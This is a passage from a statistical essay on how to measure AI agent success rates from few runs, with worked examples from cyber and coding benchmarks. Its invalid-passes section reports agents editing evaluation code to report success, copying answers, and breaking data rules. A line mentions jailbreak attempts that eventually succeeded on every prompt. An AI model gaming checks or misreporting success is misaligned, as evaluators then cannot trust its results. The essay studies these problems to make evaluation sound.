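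This calculation assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how soon it would have succeeded. Stopping the runs that look hopeless breaks that assumption. Maor Lotan and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing at random which runs to continue. They want to predict, before each task, an upper limit on the interactions it will need. If a run stops before the predicted limit, nobody knows whether the prediction was right. Counting every such run as a wrong prediction makes later predictions too cautious, and ignoring the hidden errors makes them too optimistic. They correct for this by weighting the errors they observe, so an error counts twice if its run had a 50% chance of continuing to the predicted limit.

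The curve can also show when to give up and start again. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success within 10 calls to the model and a 40% chance within 30. Three fresh attempts of 10 calls each would have a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for one attempt of 30 calls. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) makes this kind of calculation from five attempts at each of seven tasks with two models. A pass count at 30 calls would not be enough for it. The calculation also assumes that the fresh attempts are independent.

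### Milestones

Evaluators can also learn more from failures by splitting a task into milestones and testing each one separately. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this in 2024 for dangerous tasks that models rarely complete. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines the proposal in detail and expands a post that Højmark published on the AI Alignment Forum that July.

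In the milestone method, the agent starts each test as if it had already completed the earlier steps. The evaluator then multiplies the success rates. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability 0.1, so that it completes the task 1% of the time. In 100 complete runs, only about ten would get as far as the second step. If a run ends at its first failure, the 100 runs contain about 110 attempts at a step. The evaluator could divide the same number of attempts equally between the steps:

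| Design | Attempts at a step | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 complete runs | about 110 | 0.99 points | 37% |
| 55 attempts at each step | 110 | 0.60 points | 0.6% |
| 100 attempts at each step | 200 | 0.43 points | 0.005% |

For the same number of attempts, testing the milestones separately cuts the variance by a factor of 2.8. Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone method never has higher variance than testing the whole task, provided each milestone gets as many samples as the whole task would.

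The method assumes that the agent can reach the goal only by completing every milestone in a fixed order. Højmark and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, with 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell within the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were consistently too low, which is the more worrying direction of error for a dangerous capability. The true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks because the agents had found solutions that skipped or reordered the milestones.

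Multiplying the rates also assumes that the steps share no hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. In it, a hidden condition holds for 10% of complete attacks, and every step succeeds when it holds and fails otherwise. Separate tests of two steps each give a success rate of 10%. The product is 1%, but the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time.

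How much progress an agent loses when it fails also matters. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at a step it could make in deployment while the evaluator could still rule out, with 97.5% confidence, a completion probability above 1%. Under their assumptions, the limit is at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

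When an agent never passes a milestone, DeepMind falls back on expert best-of-N, in which the model proposes several next actions and an expert picks the first useful one. The method assigns a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) to choosing the i-th action. Each step therefore counts as a 50% chance even if the expert always accepts the model's first proposal, and ten trivial steps bring the estimate below 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated success on every task they tested.

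### Invalid passes

A grader usually checks only the final result, so a run may pass in a way the task was meant to rule out. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges on blogs, copied a bug fix from a project's later history, or changed the evaluation code to report success. They argue that evaluators have to read each run's log to know what a pass means.

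Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's September 2026 replication shows how invalid results can affect repeated runs of one task. Each agent had to improve working code for a model that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. Agents could check their work on 100,000 labeled flights. The experimenters then scored the delivered code on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen delayed flight a higher risk of delay than a randomly chosen punctual one. The starting code scored 0.7148.

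The main experiment paired three agent programs with two language models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, for 312 runs. Nothing carried over between runs, but the experimenters "did not try to hold the endpoint constant", so some of the variation may come from changes in the hosted service. In a follow-up with a larger model, the first and second halves of the runs had the same average score to four decimal places, which is some evidence against a steady drift.

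| Agent and model | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Best score | Runs that broke the data rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 | 0 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 | 5 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 | 1 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 | 0 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 | 3 |
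| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 | 1 |

The scores in the table exclude runs that broke the data rules. The six means differ by at most 0.0095, which is less than the median standard deviation between runs of one agent-model pairing (0.0107). In a comparison of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker pairing would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules. Five trained on the labeled file that the agents were supposed to use only for checking, and these scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the batch of flights they had to make predictions for, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. The seven highest scores in the experiment came from these ten runs.

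A pass count would depend heavily on the pass mark. If a pass meant beating the starting code, 311 of the 312 runs would pass, including nine invalid ones. If the pass mark were just above 0.7695, seven runs would pass, all of them invalid.

Removing the ten runs hardly changes the averages (the spread between the pairing means goes from 0.0098 to 0.0095), but it lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Invalid passes are therefore a bigger threat to a claim based on one success than to an average over many runs. Anyone who says a system can do something because it did it once has to check that run carefully.

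An invalid run could still produce a useful model. None of the runs had access to the hidden flights, and those that trained on the labeled file may have produced better models because they had more recent data. Following the rules also did not guarantee a lasting improvement. On flights from the following year, the valid runs of the main experiment and the follow-up kept only a third of their average gain over the starting code.

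### A count of zero

Failures can be invalid too. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in another airline benchmark's tasks had cut the measured chance of five successes in a row by nearly half.

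A broken task, which no agent can pass, is the extreme case. Anthropic's advice to suspect the task after 100 straight failures makes sense if the model has some chance of passing most tasks. Suppose that 5% of the tasks in a new benchmark are broken, and that the model's success probabilities on the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model then fails all n runs of a working task with probability 1/(n + 1), so the chance that a task is broken is 37% after 10 straight failures and 84% after 100.

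The conclusion depends on that spread. A long series of failures may be expected on a task at the edge of what models can do. Cooling Tower went unsolved until the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it, so the task was hard but not broken. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes all the graders. This proves, without any runs, that the task is solvable, but not that an agent can solve it within the budget.

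### What still depends on the rate

Defenders of success rates can answer that a claim about what a system "can" do means little without a success rate. A language model gives almost every possible next token a probability above zero. If the software samples from all of them, even a very weak model could in principle produce almost any sequence of actions, including a successful attack. To distinguish that possibility from a real capability, evaluators have to report how often the attack succeeds.

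The rate also determines how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed once. If runs are independent, the average is 1/p. At p = 0.3, that is 3.3 attempts, or at most about 330 million tokens under AISI's limit. At p = 0.001, it is 1,000 attempts and up to 100 billion tokens. Both attackers can take over the network, but a defender would worry far more about the first. The rate matters even more directly to a company that needs an agent to work every time, since pass^k falls quickly as p drops.

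Defining success more carefully also answers most of the objections. If an evaluator states the budget, checks the task, and counts only valid passes, p becomes the probability of a valid success within that budget. The binomial formula still applies to p if the runs are independent.

The alternatives also involve choices. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components but warns against checking that an agent followed particular steps, since agents often find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. A step count depends on a list of expected steps and gives a minor step as much weight as the final takeover. Time to success depends on the unit. McFadyen and colleagues count tokens, while Wiedmann and colleagues limit running time because their agents spend most of it executing code, which uses no tokens.

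These measures don't avoid the problem of shared causes either. If ten runs of "The Last Ones" all landed on one slow server, the server could distort both their average number of steps and their pass count, and a margin of error that treated the runs as independent would be too narrow for both.

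## Whether dependence between reruns can be detected, and what has been measured

Suppose ten runs of a task share one server for an afternoon. If the server affects every run alike, the runs are IID given that server, so its influence can't be detected from those ten results alone. Detecting the correlation requires comparing that afternoon's results with those from other afternoons.

### What one session can reveal

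De Finetti's theorem makes this limit precise. Exchangeable runs behave like tosses of a single coin drawn at random from a bag of coins whose biases may differ. One session uses only one coin, so it can't show whether the next session's coin would have a different bias.

The size of the count doesn't reveal dependence either. If 3 of 10 runs pass, the best-fitting independent model has p = 0.3 and gives that count a probability of 26.7%. If p varies between sessions, the probability of 3 passes is an average of the binomial formula over several values of p. None of those values gives more than 26.7%, so this model can't fit the count better than independence does. The same is true of every other count. For example, independent runs of an easy task explain ten passes out of ten at least as well as runs that tend to succeed together.

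The order of the results can reveal carry-over and drift, because both make some orders more likely than others. If order carries no information, all 120 arrangements of three successes and seven failures are equally likely. The chance that the successes fill the last three places is then 1 in 120, or 0.8%, so that result would be fair evidence that something improved along the way. Three successes in a row anywhere in the sequence have a 6.7% chance, which makes them much weaker evidence. A pass count omits the order, so evaluators would have to publish that as well.

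Ten runs are rarely enough to detect even a large change. In the earlier drift example, p falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the fifth run. An evaluator who knows when the change happened can compare the two halves with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often randomly reordering the results would produce a difference at least as large between the halves. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect this drop only 37% of the time.

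### A dispersion test across sessions

Detecting a shared session condition takes several sessions. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs in each of four sessions and gets 9, 3, 8 and 4 successes. That is 24 of 40, so the estimated success probability is 0.6 and the average count is 6. The binomial variance of each count is 10 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The dispersion test adds up the squared distances from the average and divides by that variance:

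(3² + 3² + 2² + 2²) / 2.4 = 26 / 2.4 = 10.8

If all 40 runs are independent and have the same p, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sessions. It would be 10.8 or higher about 1% of the time. Counts of 7, 5, 6 and 6 have the same total but give 2/2.4 = 0.8, which independent runs would equal or exceed 84% of the time.

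The counts also give a rough estimate of the correlation. The sample variance of 9, 3, 8 and 4 is 26/3, or 8.7, which is 3.6 times the binomial variance. With ten runs per session, a design effect of 3.6 implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.29. The estimate for the less variable counts is slightly negative, and statisticians usually replace it with zero.

The less variable counts are still poor evidence of independence, because a small experiment misses most correlations. The table gives the approximate chance that the test detects a correlation at the 5% level, assuming the sessions' success probabilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

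| Design | Correlation by session 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sessions of 10 runs | 7% | 25% | 55% |
| 20 sessions of 10 runs | 9% | 67% | 98% |
| 20 sessions of 50 runs | 38% | over 99% | over 99% |

A large effect can also go undetected with four sessions. In the two-server example, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all four sessions land on the same server, in which case their counts vary no more than counts from independent runs would.

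Pooling the test over many tasks makes it far more sensitive. With 500 problems, Bay and Yearick could measure a correlation as small as 0.0007, with a 95% interval of 0.0005 to 0.0009. Taken at face value, this means the sessions differed slightly more than they would have if the runs were independent. In one of their sessions of 256 runs, a correlation of that size would raise the variance of the number of successes by 18%. However, the sessions differed in their random seeds, and a new seed is one of the changes least likely to affect the success probability.

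### Two sessions of a coding agent

Nguyen made one of the more direct comparisons for agents in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (November 2026), running an unchanged coding agent on the same tasks in two separate sessions. The agent used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, to fix reported problems in public Python projects. Every run started in a fresh container with no network access. The agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in both sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second.

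The six-run gap between the two sessions is about what independent runs would produce. The binomial formula with a single success probability overstates the expected variation, because both sessions used the same tasks and differences in difficulty can't make their totals differ. It gives a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points, or about 9 runs, for each session of 512 runs. The agent failed 83 of the tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so only the other 35 tasks produced any variation. Nguyen uses the variation within tasks to estimate a standard deviation of 5.2 runs for one session. This implies a standard deviation of 7.4 runs for the difference between two sessions, so the observed gap is 0.8 standard deviations.

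The variation within tasks was only 34% of the pooled binomial variance, so an evaluator who compared benchmark totals with the pooled formula could overlook dependence that nearly tripled the variance. The dispersion test is reliable for one task, but for a benchmark the evaluator has to calculate the expected variance for each task and add the results.

The same agent attempted another set of 48 tasks in three sessions, with two runs of each task per session. It succeeded in 19, 21 and 20 of the 96 runs. These totals are also close together, as we would expect if the runs were independent.

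But two sessions provide only one comparison. If conditions on the day shifted the whole benchmark score with a standard deviation of 3 points, two sessions would still come out within 1.2 points of each other, as Nguyen's did, about one time in five. Nguyen's sessions also ran on one workstation, so they weren't exposed to the routing faults and silent updates that can affect a commercial service.

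Nguyen made a smaller comparison across machines, running each of 24 tasks once per pass. The agent solved 4 tasks in each of two passes on a hosted notebook with four graphics processors, and between 2 and 5 in each of seven passes on the workstation, which has one. Two of the workstation passes used a different format for tool results, and the software containing the agent changed between some of the others. Across all nine passes, the agent solved only six different tasks. Nguyen concludes that the comparison rules out a large difference between the machines but not a modest one.

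Repeated scores from a hosted service were steady too. The agents in Nguyen's study were built for a competition whose organizers score each entry on hidden tasks. One public entry, which used a larger Gemma model, was resubmitted unchanged and solved between 8 and 11 of 58 tasks in each of ten scorings. At that success rate, the pooled binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.8 tasks, and ten draws with that much variation would typically span about nine tasks rather than three. The narrow range doesn't prove independence, since differences in difficulty between tasks also reduce the spread, but it makes large shifts between scorings unlikely.

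### Ten passes through SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues provide much more data, with ten passes through the benchmark in each of twelve configurations, or 60,000 runs in total. They describe the variation between passes as substantial and warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. That warning is sound whether or not the runs are independent, so it leaves open whether the scores varied more than scores from independent runs would.

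If runs are independent given the task, a pass's score has variance w/500, where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues don't report w, but their text gives both pass@5 and pass^5 for two configurations, and these nearly determine it. For a single task, write v for p(1 − p). Then

pass@5 − pass^5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − p⁵ = 5v(1 − v)

The agent DeepSWE-preview, in a software setup called R2E-Gym, had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference, 0.374, is the average of 5v(1 − v). Since v can't exceed 0.25, 1 − v is at least 0.75, so w, the average of v, is at most 0.374/3.75, or 0.100. The curve 5v(1 − v) also bends downward, so its average can't exceed its value at w. Therefore w is at least the smaller solution of 5w(1 − w) = 0.374, which is 0.081. The standard deviation of a pass's score should then be between 1.3 and 1.4 points.

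The table compares this prediction with the observed spread. The third row uses a similar but looser calculation, based on pass@1 and the 24.9-point rise from pass@1 to pass@5.

| Agent and setup | Average score | Observed standard deviation (points) | Predicted by independence given the task | Pooled binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, temperature 1.0 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 2.1 |
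| Devstral-2, nano-agent, temperature 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 2.1 |

The observed values are close to those expected if reruns are independent. A standard deviation estimated from ten passes is typically off by about a quarter, so the small excess in the first row is only weak evidence of dependence.

In all twelve configurations the spread was below the pooled binomial figure. The closest was Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points against 1.9. Independent runs would get that close only if all the tasks had similar success probabilities, which is unlikely on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard bugs. The runs in that configuration may be somewhat dependent, but its estimate is also the most extreme of twelve imprecise ones, so chance could account for much of the excess.

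This comparison can detect conditions that raise or lower results on many tasks together during one pass, but not a condition that lasted through all ten passes. It also can't detect a condition that helps some tasks and hurts others, because each pass has only one run of each task and the effects would cancel in the total.

### Excess variation, or agents that suit particular tasks

The main statistical evidence against independence comes from models fitted to several agents at once. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that a beta-binomial model fits results much better than a binomial one on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Allowing for the extra variation hardly changed the ranking of agents but showed that standard methods substantially underestimate uncertainty.

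Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, fit a model of the same kind and write it out in full. Their benchmark asks ten inexpensive language models to rediscover 95 known security flaws in real software. Each model scans the code for each flaw four times, with and without a generated briefing on the code. The log-odds that scanner i finds flaw j in one pass are

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = α + θᵢ − δⱼ

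Here θᵢ is the scanner's strength, δⱼ is the flaw's difficulty and α is the overall level. Researchers in educational testing call this a Rasch model. In the binomial version, the four passes are independent with probability pᵢⱼ. In the beta-binomial version, each pairing of a scanner with a flaw draws its own probability from a beta distribution centered on pᵢⱼ, and all four passes use that probability. A parameter κ controls the spread, and the correlation between two passes is 1/(κ + 1). When κ is small, passes therefore agree more often than independent ones would, although the paper mistakenly says the opposite when it describes κ in words.

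Simecek and colleagues compared the binomial and beta-binomial versions of the model by how well they predicted counts left out of the fit, using a logarithmic score where higher is better. The beta-binomial version scored 155 points higher, with a standard error of 21. They concluded that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

But the probability drawn for each pairing of scanner and flaw could be permanent rather than specific to the session. If it is specific to the session, the passes share a cause, and a new probability would be drawn in a later session. It could be permanent because a scanner may be unusually good at finding one flaw and unusually bad at finding another. The Rasch model gives each scanner a single strength, so it predicts the same probability, say 0.5, for two equally difficult flaws. If the scanner finds one 90% of the time and the other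 10% of the time, four independent passes at each will often give counts of 4 and 0. The binomial version gives these counts a low probability, and the beta-binomial version accommodates them by adjusting κ. With only one set of passes per pairing, any set of counts is equally probable under both explanations, so a better fit can't favor either.

Other results in the same paper suggest that permanent differences account for part of the excess. One pass by each of the four leading models finds 68 flaws on average, whereas four passes by the strongest find 65. The other three are individually weaker, so they must be finding flaws that the strongest tends to miss. Simecek and colleagues also tried a binomial model in which success depends more sharply on a scanner's strength for some flaws than for others. This accounted for 45 of the 155 points without any dependence between passes. The remaining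 110 could come from further specialization, shared causes or both.

The single concentration parameter in Buran and Čadek's model has the same ambiguity, so their result shows extra variation but doesn't show that reruns share causes. UK AISI likewise found that a beta-binomial model fits agents' results on GAIA better than a binomial one. Success rates on GAIA's tasks cluster around two levels, so differences between tasks could explain much of the better fit.

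A second session would separate the explanations. If an agent is permanently good at a task, it will do well again, but if its earlier success came from a session condition, its new count will be a fresh draw. This check is possible for one agent in Nguyen's data. If runs are independent given the task, the variation within tasks implies a correlation of about 0.89 between the task counts in the two sessions. The observed correlation was 0.92, and 99 of the 128 tasks had the same count both times. At least on that workstation, there is no sign that the tasks' success probabilities were redrawn for the second session.

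### Two explanations of one pass@k curve

Curves that show how pass@k rises with the number of attempts, averaged over a benchmark, can't settle the matter either. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted such curves for several language models on mathematics and coding problems in two ways. In one, the attempts are independent but the problems differ in difficulty, with failure probabilities that follow a beta distribution. In the other, every problem has the same failure probability q, but the attempts are correlated, so k attempts count as only

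k_eff = 1 + 1/2^a + 1/3^a + … + 1/k^a

independent ones, and the chance that they all fail is q raised to the power k_eff. If a = 0, every attempt counts in full. If a = 0.5, 100 attempts count as about 19, and if a = 1, they count as about 5. Both versions matched the data well for large k. Levi presents the second as an effective description that reproduces the curves, not as a measurement of correlation.

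De Finetti's theorem explains why the two can look alike. Suppose that half the tasks in one benchmark always have p = 0.9, the other half always have p = 0.1, and all runs are independent. In a second benchmark, all the tasks are alike, but each task draws either 0.9 or 0.1 afresh in every session. Within one session, both benchmarks have the same average curve:

pass@k = 1 − ½(0.1^k + 0.9^k)

In both benchmarks, pass@k rises from 50% at k = 1 to 59% at k = 2 and 83% at k = 10. The full set of success counts from one session would also look the same. In a second session, the same tasks would be easy again in the first benchmark, while in the second benchmark a new set of tasks, on average half the total, would be easy.

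Schaeffer and colleagues show that varying difficulty is enough to explain the shape of many real curves. On any one task with independent attempts, the chance that all k fail shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−pk) when p is small. Averaged over a benchmark, it often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. This happens if the proportion of tasks with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b − 1) when p is close to zero, because

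∫ p^(b − 1) e^(−pk) dp is proportional to k^(−b)

As k grows, the easier tasks stop contributing failures, and the few tasks with very small p keep the average failure rate up. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that a power law requires such a tail of hard tasks. But the proof assumes that attempts on each task are independent, so it doesn't rule out correlated attempts as another cause.

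They offer some supporting evidence. Attempts to get harmful answers from Llama 3 8B eventually succeeded on every prompt, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. For other models, the exponent estimated from individual tasks' success rates closely matched the one estimated from the average curve. Because both estimates come from the same pass counts, their agreement supports the choice of distribution more than it supports independence.

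How researchers interpret a beta-binomial fit therefore depends on what they assume. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the distribution to pass counts and interpret its spread as differences in difficulty between problems. They explicitly assume that each attempt is an independent Bernoulli draw with a fixed probability for its problem, and they exclude methods in which an attempt learns from earlier ones. Simecek and colleagues use the same kind of distribution but account for difficulty separately, so they interpret the remaining spread as correlation between passes.

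### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would run the same tasks many times in each of many sessions, with the sessions randomly assigned to days, hours and machines. The tasks should have middling success rates, because tasks that always pass or always fail provide almost no information about correlation. In Nguyen's two sessions, 93 of the 128 tasks were of this kind. An evaluator could choose 30 suitable tasks in a pilot, then make ten new runs of each task in each of 20 sessions spread over several weeks.

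That design needs 6,000 runs, a tenth of the number that Bjarnason and colleagues made. Nguyen's workstation completes about 250 runs an hour with a small model, so the runs themselves would take about a day. The evaluator should shuffle the order of the tasks within each session and record each run's start time and software version. An evaluator comparing agents should also alternate between them. Nguyen did this in a separate experiment, running five versions of an agent back to back on each task and varying which went first.

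The evaluator would then apply the dispersion test to each task and add up the results. With 30 tasks and 20 sessions, the combined test has 570 degrees of freedom. If conditions affect each task separately, it would detect a correlation of 0.02 between runs in the same session about 88% of the time. That correlation widens the margin of error on a ten-run count by only 9%. To detect conditions that affect all the tasks at once, the evaluator would compare the session totals with the variation expected within tasks. This comparison would detect such conditions about 80% of the time if they made the average score vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 3 points.

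The evaluator should repeat the design with each provider, because the company serving the model is part of the configuration. Extra variation between one provider's sessions is evidence that runs in the same session share a cause, while a difference between two providers' averages shows only that their configurations differ. The sealed, deterministic setup with fresh seeds described earlier would be a useful control, because its runs are independent by construction. If the hosted sessions vary more than the control sessions, the likely source is the hosting or the environment.

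Estimating the correlation between reruns would be expensive for long agent tasks. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, 20 sessions of ten attempts at "The Last Ones" could use 20 billion tokens, 20 times the limit for the original ten attempts. Evaluators may have to estimate the correlation on cheaper tasks that use the same servers and software, and assume that it also holds for the long tasks.

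## What small pass counts can support

Evaluators seldom know how strongly their runs are correlated, so readers of a published count have to first assume independence, then consider how much the conclusion would change without it. Even if the runs are independent, ten of them leave a lot of uncertainty about p.

### Two intervals for 3 of 10

The simplest 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. For 3 passes in 10 runs, this gives a range of 2% to 58%. The method is poor for small counts, and for 0 or 10 passes in 10 runs it gives a margin of zero, even though the true pass rate is still uncertain.

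An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the values of p that are compatible with the observed count. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. If p were at the lower end, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

For any true p, at least 95% of sets of ten independent runs will produce an exact interval that contains p. The actual percentage is usually higher because counts are whole numbers. When p = 0.3, for example, every count from 0 to 6 gives an interval that contains 0.3, and 98.9% of sets have a count in that range.

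A Bayesian interval instead starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the runs. Three successes and seven failures multiply the prior by p³(1 − p)⁷. If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, the result is a beta distribution with shape parameters 4 and 8, whose middle 95% runs from 11% to 61%.

| Count | Exact 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval, all values of p equally plausible beforehand |
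|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 72% to 99.8% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | 22% to 40% |

If the prior and the binomial model are right, p has a 95% chance of being inside the Bayesian interval. Many people wrongly interpret the exact interval this way. The Bayesian interval, however, isn't guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time for every particular p. When p = 0.3, it contains it only 92% of the time.

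The interval also depends on the prior, which matters a good deal with ten runs. No model before Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", so someone might reasonably have expected a low success rate. With a beta prior with parameters 1 and 9, which has a mean of 10%, 3 successes in 10 runs give an interval of 6% to 40%. The choice of prior would make much less difference with 100 runs.

### Perfect counts and counts of zero

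The exact limits have a simple formula when every run has the same result. If all n runs succeed, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025. If all n runs fail, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Runs, all with the same result | Lower limit on p if all succeed | Upper limit on p if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 29% | 71% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
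| 20 | 83% | 17% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

Five failures in a row are compatible with a system that succeeds half the time. High reliability is also hard to establish, because an evaluator would need 368 straight successes to put the lower confidence limit on the success rate above 99%.

### Comparing 3 of 10 with 6 of 10

In May 2026, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier one (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

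Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 runs. If the checkpoints were equally good, all 167,960 ways of placing those successes among the runs would be equally likely. The earlier checkpoint gets three or fewer successes in 31,060 of them (18.5%). Gaps at least as large in the other direction are equally likely, so the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference, is 0.37. By the usual 5% standard, these two counts do not establish an improvement.

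The counts also don't establish that there was no improvement. If the true success probabilities were 0.3 and 0.6, Fisher's test on ten runs of each checkpoint would detect the difference only 12% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 50 runs of each. Since the earlier checkpoint passed 3 of 10 runs, the newer one would have needed to pass at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be significant. A Bayesian calculation that treats all success probabilities as equally plausible beforehand gives a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint has the higher success probability. The counts are therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

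In the more famous comparison, Mythos Preview passed 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 0 of 10, which gives a p-value of 0.21. Mythos Preview has certainly done the task, but the pass counts alone are only modest evidence that its success rate is higher than Opus 4.6's.

Step counts can add a lot of information because they distinguish between failures. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's seven failures all stopped before step 20, and the newer checkpoint's four failures all got past step 25. A rank test orders all 20 runs by progress and checks whether one checkpoint's runs tend to rank higher. It would give a p-value of about 0.02, compared with 0.37 from pass counts alone.

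A test like that needs the result of each run, but AISI published averages and a chart of the range from the worst run to the best. Even if the earlier checkpoint's seven failed runs had all stopped at the same point, the 95% margin of error on its average of 22 steps would be about 5 steps. The 6-step lead over Opus 4.6, whose average also has a margin of error, is therefore less certain than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues also group the 32 steps into nine milestones, so an extra five steps may come from overcoming a single obstacle.

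Results on other tasks also help. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, where the newer one scored 3 of 10, a test that combines both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07. A wider set of tests provides stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines results from many cyber benchmarks into one index. It separates an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a "much stronger" April version that went to partner organizations. It is reasonable to believe that Mythos Preview improved, but mostly because of evidence other than the scores of 3 of 10 and 6 of 10.

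### The Zero Energy evaluation

AISI published a more lopsided set of counts on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy represents the computer systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not leave a weak route in it for models to find, as it had in "The Last Ones." According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a path by themselves in a network whose design had passed a security review.

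*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes the report. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its architecture. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research and gave it no further guidance. The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

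| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished; a fault ended a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Most headlines gave the figures from its best run, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that, according to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

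AISI also observed behavior that no count could have shown. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that rating is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. A single valid success would meet that criterion, so the other 22 mainly show how reliable the ability is.

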